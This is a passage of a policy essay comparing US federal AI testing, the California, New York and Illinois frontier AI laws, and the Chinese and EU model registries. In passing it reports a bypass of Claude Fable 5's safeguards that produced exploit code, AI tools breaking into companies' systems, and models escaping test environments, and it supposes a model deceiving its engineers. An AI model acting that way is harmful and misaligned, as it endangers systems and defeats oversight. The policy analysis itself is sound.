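Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but says it builds significant institutional architecture. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests the order could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Both firms were advising clients on what to prepare for, and their reading is close to the capacity claim.

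But the order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, not CAISI. NIST's director was only one of the officials they had to consult. A week later, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

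Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the pause. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to publish its research where possible. He valued the DeepSeek evaluations because they had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. The revoked duty, whose reports were secret, never gained a defender like him. If CAISI stops publishing, it may gradually lose such support.

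### Stopping a model without a reporting duty

On 12 June, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing under its own process, but the department imposed this requirement under other laws. It covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

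The department relied on a 2018 export law and on rules meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

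The information that prompted the letter came from another company. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same.

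CAISI's known contribution came later, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, so the public learned of its findings from the company whose model it had tested.

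Critics thought the government had overreacted. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models* reports that more than 100 security professionals signed a letter warning that the controls took a useful tool away from defenders. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to assess the Amazon research, concluded that the technique was ordinary defensive work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish its directive. Outsiders therefore could not fully judge its reasons.

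According to the capacity claim, a government with more capacity should act faster or make fewer mistakes. The federal government acted three days after Anthropic released the models, but it moved that quickly because of Amazon's report. If the critics are right, it also made a mistake that a quick comparison with other models could have prevented. CAISI had the skills to make that comparison. Either nobody asked it to before 12 June, or officials had reasons for acting that they have not made public.

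### A secret framework and a public accord

The June order gave officials until 1 August to agree a voluntary framework with developers. A White House official said they met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026).

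The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. Under the order, the framework was expected to cover early access, confidentiality, security and the protection of trade secrets. The results that would make a model "covered" and the method for choosing trusted partners remain secret. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that smaller developers complained about being left out. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

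Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the limit, and an attacker could learn which skills to look for. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, and that the tests be assessed by government-funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money.

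On 29 September the White House turned to a public accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. It calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as instructions to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

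The accord includes outside audits, which Winter and Bullock treat as the step after reporting. But an auditor who reports to a company's board may not tell the government anything. The accord could therefore improve safety inside the companies while adding little to what officials know. It is also the kind of voluntary programme that reduced support for regulation in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's experiments. However, the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

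The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton took office in August and had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). The commission enforces disclosure rules for companies that sell shares to the public, so Clayton has experience with compulsory reporting. The task force could combine what the NSA, CAISI and other agencies know, but it could not by itself require companies to disclose more.

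### What officials learn and what they miss

The government now gets more information about some models than the reporting duty would have given it, but less about the industry as a whole. The table compares the rule proposed in 2024 with the arrangements in place in 2026.

| | Reporting rule proposed in 2024 | Voluntary arrangements of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Companies report every quarter on the next six months | Companies may show officials a model under development |
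| Large computing clusters | Companies report them | The June order does not mention them |
| Dangerous capabilities | Companies report results of their own tests | Officials can test the model, sometimes without its safeguards |
| A company that declines | Breaks the law | Breaks no rule |

Anthropic's promises after the June dispute show how much a willing company may provide. It offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways around those safeguards, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It also offered staff to work with government evaluators and computing power for their research. Companies had no earlier federal duty to provide either.

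The main gap is in timing. Suppose a company trains a very capable model in March, uses it internally for research all summer, and plans to release it to trusted partners on 1 October. Under the 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department would normally have heard about the training before it began. Under the June order, the 30 days of access would not begin until 1 September unless the company chose to show officials the model sooner. If the model had deceived its engineers in May, or a thief had copied it in June, the government might not have known it existed.

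Coverage is also incomplete. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers may decline to take part, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The June order's tests cover only cyberattacks. CAISI also looks at biological and chemical threats, but the five companies it had agreements with in May did not include Meta. The president can still survey AI companies under the Defense Production Act, but the June order does not use that power.

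### How far CAISI supports the capacity claim

CAISI is good evidence that a government can keep expertise through a change of party. The administration that revoked its predecessor's AI order kept the testing institute, renewed its agreements and more than doubled the number of participating companies. When the Commerce Department needed to have Anthropic's safeguards examined in June 2026, it already had a trained team.

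This evidence supports the capacity claim much more strongly for testing bodies than for reporting duties. The institute did not grow out of Biden's reporting duty, and its staff learned by testing models that companies had agreed to share. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department credits the January 2024 survey with any part of CAISI's work. A critic of reporting laws could reasonably conclude that governments should fund testing bodies without requiring companies to report.

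Testers can examine only the models they know about and can obtain. Under a reporting duty, CAISI would learn which companies were training powerful models, including those that had not volunteered for testing. Testing and reporting therefore fill different gaps, and experience since 2025 shows what a government can do with testing alone.

Companies can benefit from consenting to tests, since CAISI may find flaws they missed and a good result helps them reassure customers and officials. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the White House restricted the center's publications. But a company has the least reason to consent when it suspects its model will do badly, which is when the government most needs access.

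Since June 2026, developers' consent has also been less than fully voluntary. A developer that refuses to cooperate knows that the Commerce Department has already used export controls to force one company's models off the market. On 26 June another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic made its promises of access just as the department lifted the controls, although it had worked with government testers for almost two years before the dispute. This pressure may keep companies cooperating, but it depends on a legal theory that a court could reject.

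The transfer of the leading role to the NSA is also a problem for the capacity claim. The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than a standards body does, and it can use secret intelligence. But CAISI had the relationships with developers and the experience of more than 40 evaluations. How much of that reached the new process depends on cooperation between agencies that were reportedly competing for the work. By September 2026, who should run the tests had also become the main dispute in Senate talks on an AI bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

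Funding is also uncertain. The June order relies on money that Congress has already provided. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds in its 2027 budget for one of the order's main projects, a centre for sharing information about software flaws. Adding duties without money can leave each office with less capacity than it had before.

### New capabilities as the reason for the return

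CAISI's existence throughout 2025 did not make the White House want more oversight. That changed after Mythos showed how well a model could hack. Within about two months, officials had considered compulsory Pentagon tests, signed three new testing agreements, issued an executive order and forced a company to withdraw two models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the May agreements as a sharp change from an approach that prioritized rapid innovation.

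The details also suggest that the danger from Mythos mattered more than the existence of CAISI. The June order concentrates on cyberattacks, the risk Mythos had made obvious, rather than the wider range of risks CAISI was already studying, and it gives the main decisions to the NSA. The export controls followed a report from Amazon. If CAISI had closed in January 2025, the White House would probably still have responded to Mythos, and the NSA could have tested models for hacking ability.

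This is a strong argument against the idea that a modest institution creates the will to regulate, but a weaker one against the capacity claim, which concerns how well a government acts once it wants to. A new testing body in May 2026 would have had to recruit experts, agree terms for handling trade secrets and persuade companies to hand over unreleased models. CAISI had already done all this, so it could add three companies by 5 May, although it may have begun negotiating with them before Mythos appeared.

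The same events also weaken the lock-in claim, because officials used export controls within weeks of signing new agreements and a voluntary order. If voluntary testing had satisfied them, they should have been slower to use compulsory powers. In the bargaining model, Mythos increased the strictness that decision-makers wanted by more than any reassurance from the earlier arrangements reduced it. But the Commerce Department acted without a vote in Congress, so its decision shows that officials could move past a modest measure, not that a majority of legislators would.

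## California's transparency law as a pattern for other laws

State legislators have voted on frontier AI bills since 2024. California was the first state to enact one, SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If using a modest law as a template locks in its limits, later laws should require no more than SB 53 does, even where their sponsors wanted more.

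### The stronger bill that came first

California nearly enacted a stronger law, SB 1047. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

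From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement to the attorney general about the harms the model could cause. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

SB 1047 would still have let developers judge for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable and release models without official approval, so it was not a licensing law. But the attorney general could have challenged their judgement in court and asked for an order to stop a violation.

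Newsom objected that the bill would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). On the day he vetoed it, he announced that he had asked leading experts to help the state develop workable rules based on evidence about frontier models (Governor of California, 2024).

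### What SB 53 kept and dropped

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the limit on risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the audits, the executive's statement and the customer checks.

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires every developer of a model above the threshold to publish simple facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also prohibits these developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

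Most of the other duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so.

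The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. Suppose a company with $400 million in revenue trains a model above the threshold and then hides a critical incident. It has broken the law, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to it.

SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. Those penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's penalties are smaller but easier to trigger, because a developer can be fined for a missing document alone.

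SB 53 also covers fewer incidents than SB 1047 would have. Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft counts as a critical incident only once it results in death or injury. The state could therefore go without a warning when it would be most useful.

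*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to technology industry lobbying. A California Assembly committee analysis likewise describes changes made to address opponents' concerns. So SB 53 was partly a compromise with the companies it regulates, and a state that copies its wording adopts that compromise too.

### A definition overtaken within months

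SB 1047's cost threshold would have become outdated almost immediately. In December 2024, three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, roughly an eighteenth of SB 1047's threshold. This figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, but SB 1047 would have left them out too, because it counted only the market price of the computing.

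V3 was also well below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, but the $100 million training-cost threshold would have changed only with inflation. If officials had responded to DeepSeek by lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 operations, V3 would have exceeded it, but the law would still not have covered the model because its training cost less than $100 million.

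Falling prices could also have removed models from the law's coverage. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million. If that cost halved, the same run would cost about $85 million, and the law would no longer apply.

SB 53 solves this second problem by dropping the cost condition. It also counts the computation a developer uses to improve a model after the original training, which matters because companies now rely heavily on such later training. But it still would not have covered V3. That may have been the right result for V3, since the legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier and nobody had shown that V3 posed a catastrophic risk. However, the law also will not cover a model that does pose such a risk if it needs no more computation than V3 did. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind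 the frontier may become dangerous and that the state may then need another law.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rule, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. The final law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider federal and international standards, and whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them. The clause does not require it to consider whether companies should have stronger duties, such as audits.

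Even a simple correction could take almost two years. If a new training method made the threshold obsolete in February 2027, the department's next scheduled report would be due by January 2028. The legislature could pass an amendment that summer, which would normally take effect in January 2029. Legislators could act before the report, but the annual review wouldn't require them to.

### Why the same text could be worse in Congress

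ARI considers SB 53 a good first step for California, but in November 2025 it called the law "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. It objected to four gaps, including the lack of a way to update the law.

The law also gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on journalists or whistleblowers exposing violations, or on the attorney general suspecting them. Newsom's expert group had concluded that transparency alone was not enough and that companies' claims needed independent verification. SB 53 cites the group's report in its findings but does not require that verification.

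The law also sets no minimum standard. ARI points out that a company could publish a framework explaining that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could later abandon a promise by publishing a new framework. SB 53 requires the company to justify such a change publicly, which may be embarrassing, but a bad justification isn't a violation. The penalties can even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises monthly tests and misses one risks a penalty of up to $1 million, which it could avoid by promising no tests.

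SB 53 contains no emergency powers. If a company finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use, the law requires it to reduce the risk only if the company's own framework does. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough."

California's active legislature can repair these gaps more easily than Congress can. If Congress had enacted SB 1047's definition in September 2024, DeepSeek would have exposed the weakness of its cost threshold by Christmas, and Congress would have had to pass another law to fix it. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change which developers the law covers, what their frameworks must contain and which incidents they must report. It also wants officials to have the authority to set standards and respond to emergencies.

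As an example of a better rule, ARI cited the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed in June 2025. That version, which was not yet law, required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

### New York gives up its limit on releases

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Legislators introduced the amendments in January, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that text similar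 to California's law replaced much of the original bill.

New York's final law dropped the bill's limit on risky releases. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors had wanted stronger guardrails. The legislature had voted for a stronger duty, but the state ended up with a law close to California's, as we would expect if modest laws lock in weaker rules by becoming templates for other states.

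The amendments also changed which companies have the main duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a revenue test replaced one based on computing, which narrowed the group of large developers. Suppose a new company raises $5 billion from investors and trains a frontier model before selling anything. A test based on computing could cover it, but neither California's revenue test nor New York's new one would treat it as large.

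Copying California's definition also improved New York's law by removing the $100 million cost condition. The original bill had repeated that condition from SB 1047, months after DeepSeek had shown how quickly such a figure can become outdated.

In other respects New York's final terms are stronger than California's, with a shorter deadline for incident reports and higher penalties for repeated violations. Its new office can also add reporting requirements by rule, so it could do more than California's Department of Technology to keep the law up to date. However, the office cannot restore the limit on releases.

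It is hard to know what Hochul would have done if SB 53 had not existed. She could have vetoed the bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, or negotiated a different compromise that was just as weak. SB 53 made it easier to ask for a weaker bill, because a large state had already enacted a law the industry could accept. It may also have prevented a veto by giving a doubtful governor terms she was willing to sign.

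### Illinois adds outside audits

Illinois enacted the third of these laws, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires outside audits. The table compares them with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act, final text (2026) | Illinois act (2026) |
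|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Legal limit on risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
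| Outside audit | Every year | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from 2028 the Illinois act will require a large developer to hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

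These audits close the first gap ARI identified, but not the second. An auditor checks a company against the framework the company wrote. Suppose the framework promises one test before each release to check whether the model can help with biological weapons, but the test is too weak to reveal a dangerous model. The company can pass that part of the audit by running the test every time. The auditor may recommend improvements where the company has broken its obligations, but the law does not set a standard for a good test.

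The path-dependence argument predicts this combination, since California's text made audits easy to add but supplied no safety standards. So the first law seems to have influenced which kind of stronger duty was easiest to add, without preventing lawmakers from adding one.

Illinois also seems to have borrowed from SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed. That bill would have required yearly audits that assessed internal controls, and would have made companies keep the full audit report for as long as the model was available plus five years. The Illinois act contains close equivalents of all these terms. It also starts the 72-hour period when a company learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, a phrase found in SB 1047. A vetoed bill can therefore serve as a template too, which weakens the idea that later legislators can copy only the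 first successful law.

The shared definitions also predate SB 53. SB 1047 had already used 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order, and its definition of a computing cluster used the order's figures for network speed and capacity. Some of the resemblance between the state laws would probably exist even if California had never enacted SB 53.

In its November 2025 critique, ARI noted that members of both parties had introduced bills with outside audits in Illinois and Michigan. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, but Michigan's bill had not become law by then. If passed, Michigan's bill would have gone further than SB 53 on verification.

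A single state can raise the standard for the whole country because the same few companies operate everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, and Dougherty (2026) reports legislators' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A company that must have its compliance audited in Illinois will probably not run a separate, unaudited safety programme for California. While federal law leaves the states free to act, which state has the strictest law therefore matters more than which state legislated first.

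Three laws are a small sample, and all three are bills that passed. A fuller test would include every state bill on frontier AI and check whether its sponsors removed stronger duties before the first vote because SB 53 had made those duties look extreme. The final texts show little about such decisions.

### California returns to the ideas it rejected

California does not appear to have amended SB 53 by late November 2026, but it has passed other laws alongside it. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that companies need in order to comply with state law.

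These two laws regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire them. The timing is also awkward because Illinois will require its first audits a year before California's deadline for opening the registry. Newsom's office described the laws as the first of their kind, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification of AI, after Connecticut and Virginia. In the same session, California did require independent child safety audits for companies that offer companion chatbots, so legislators were willing to require outside audits, at least where children were at risk.

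Later in September, Newsom ordered state agencies to work on stronger rules. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order responded to alarm over AI systems escaping their developers' control and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), the order asked experts to consider independent audits and a shutdown requirement, but did not impose the latter.

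The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, go further than SB 1047. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's training and use, wider incident reporting, and authority for officials to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input. SB 1047 would have left companies to write their own safety protocols and decide when to shut a model down.

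Most of these proposals would need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on them, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature passes them, California will have gone from transparency to state control in less than two years. The lock-in claim will look much stronger if companies instead get them weakened into another disclosure law.

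The recommendations are already evidence against the idea that a modest law uses up the political will for a stronger one. The governor who vetoed the stronger bill and signed the weaker one now wants more than the stronger bill would have required. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, has also urged the legislature to enact the new recommendations.

The evidence that SB 53 caused this change is much weaker. Newsom's office cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments, as well as concern about self-improving AI. It did not credit SB 53's confidential reports. As with Claude Mythos and the federal government, new AI capabilities may explain the renewed interest better than any earlier law does.

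There are still some signs of growing capacity. The agency that prepared the recommendations consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. That office has also hired Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues on how California should carry out the law. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policies, which is close to the capacity claim. But it also predicts that California's early choices, such as how much detail to require in frameworks, will shape its management of AI risk for years. If officials accept vague frameworks in the first year, companies may come to regard them as sufficient.

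### Why some companies opposed a modest law

The AI companies that opposed SB 53 as a first step towards heavier rules predicted, much as supporters of the capacity claim did, that a reporting law would make stronger regulation easier. The two groups disagreed about whether this was desirable.

From a company's point of view, it is easiest to resist before the first law passes. Once that law is in place, legislators can add an audit or a shorter deadline with little political risk, while the companies pay for the extra work. If each state adds one duty of its own, a company may face a set of rules that no single legislature would have passed.

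Events in Illinois fit this prediction. Nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois had adopted its main definitions and added compulsory audits. But in New York, SB 53 helped the industry. Hochul could use its text to replace a bill that would have restricted model releases, so companies that had fought SB 53 in 2025 had reason to welcome its influence a few months later.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws for a different reason. It warned that the state was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies with conflicting requirements. The objection is serious because auditors need an agreed standard, and companies might have to repeat the same work for each state that sets its own. SB 53 partly avoids this problem for incident reports by letting California accept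 compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict. It has no similar provision for audits because it does not require them.

OpenAI, by contrast, supported both auditing laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do rather than how much computation went into them. A company that expects regulation has reason to prefer one national law to several state laws. Such requirements would also avoid the problem that DeepSeek exposed, but they would need reliable ways to measure capabilities, which neither SB 53 nor the laws modelled on it provide.

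## Registries and information powers in use: China, the European Union and California

China has run an algorithm registry since 2022. California's transparency law, SB 53, has required incident reports since 1 January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. All three governments have since faced technology or events that officials did not foresee when writing the rules. Their experience can show whether an information measure helps against new or more serious risks.

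### China's registry before ChatGPT

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, created its registry for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products people see. The rules behind the registry took effect on 1 March 2022, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Catastrophic risk played no part in these rules. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) attributes the shape of China's AI rules to face-swapping apps, investigative journalism and ideas promoted by companies. One magazine investigation, for example, described how delivery platforms' algorithms pushed riders to take risks on the road.

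A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. On paper, it has ten working days after launching the service to submit its name, the type of service and algorithm, and its own assessment of the algorithm's security. The CAC then issues a filing number and publishes a summary of the filing.

*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examines the registry's user manual to find out what officials ask for. Companies have to describe the data they used to train an algorithm and state whether it processes biometric or other personal information. The public sees much less of this information than the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does.

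### Reusing the registry for generative AI

The CAC reused the registry twice within 18 months. Its rules on "deep synthesis" (images, sound, video and text that AI has generated or altered) took effect in January 2023, and its rules on generative AI followed in August. Both sets of rules required companies to file through the existing registry if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The deep synthesis rules also extended this duty to companies that supply the technology to other businesses.

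The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It already had a registry and rules on who must file, and the largest internet companies already knew how to file. In a 2023 Carnegie Endowment paper on how China makes AI rules, Sheehan compared reusable tools like the registry to scaffolding that makes each new rule easier to build.

This is the capacity claim applied to China, and it fits the dates. But the dates cannot show how long the CAC would have taken without the registry. A government so concerned with online speech would probably have regulated chatbots quickly anyway.

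Officials also seem to have learned that the original filing told them too little about generative AI. Unlike a recommendation algorithm, which ranks existing material, a chatbot can write something nobody has checked. The CAC therefore added a second filing. A company offering generative AI must file its algorithm with the central CAC and the service with the CAC's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*).

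A technical standard from February 2024 describes the tests behind the second filing. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate sample of questions that it ought to refuse. Officials can learn from these results how a model behaves, which they could not learn from a description of its algorithm.

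MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 generative AI services completed the national filing in 2025, or about 37 a month, and that the total since April 2024 reached 748. The CAC added 72 more in March and April 2026, about the same pace, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Officials who process this many filings get far more practice than an American office that receives filings from five companies, although most of the services are probably much less capable than a frontier model.

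### From filing to permission

Scholars disagree about whether China's registry now works like a licensing system. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts the views of two experts. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who have observed that many AI companies only have to register their security assessments with local offices and do not need a licence before launch. Sheehan writes that in practice regulators began to treat registration more like licensing.

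There are two procedures, which may explain part of the disagreement. An application that only calls a model already on file can be registered with a local regulator, and MLex counts 330 such registrations in 2025. A company that launches its own chatbot has to submit test results and wait.

If Sheehan is right, Chinese regulators turned a filing into a form of permission within about two years, without a new statute. Stronger statutory support came later, in an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026. The legal guide that describes the two filings, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), treats the amendment's provision on monitoring and assessing AI risks as the foundation for all of China's AI rules. Registration in China appears to have been the "foot in the door" that *AI Model Registries* denied it would be in America.

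However, China's experience is poor evidence about political will, because the CAC writes its own rules and does not have to win the deciding vote in a legislature. An American or European agency that treated a filing as a licence without the legal authority to do so would soon face a lawsuit.

The registry also still reflects the government's original concern with what people see and say online. The February 2024 standard told companies to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no tests for these dangers. Recent enforcement has focused on online content. In late 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, the CAC was acting against people who used AI to impersonate public figures in livestream sales, and against missing labels on AI-generated content. The bulletin also describes draft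 rules on AI services that imitate human companions.

The condition for filing helps explain this. The CAC carried the 2022 criterion, influence on public opinion, into both later sets of rules. The generative AI rules also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore train a model able to design a pathogen, use it only in its own laboratory, and have no duty to file it under these rules. This supports the template version of the lock-in claim, because officials added tests and a second filing to the first law's structure but kept its criterion for which AI must be filed.

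### What the European Commission can demand

In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act lets the Commission both demand information and act on what it finds. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission keeps a public list of such models, which amounts to a small registry. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

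The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the European market, or withdraw it. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for ignoring a request for information. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

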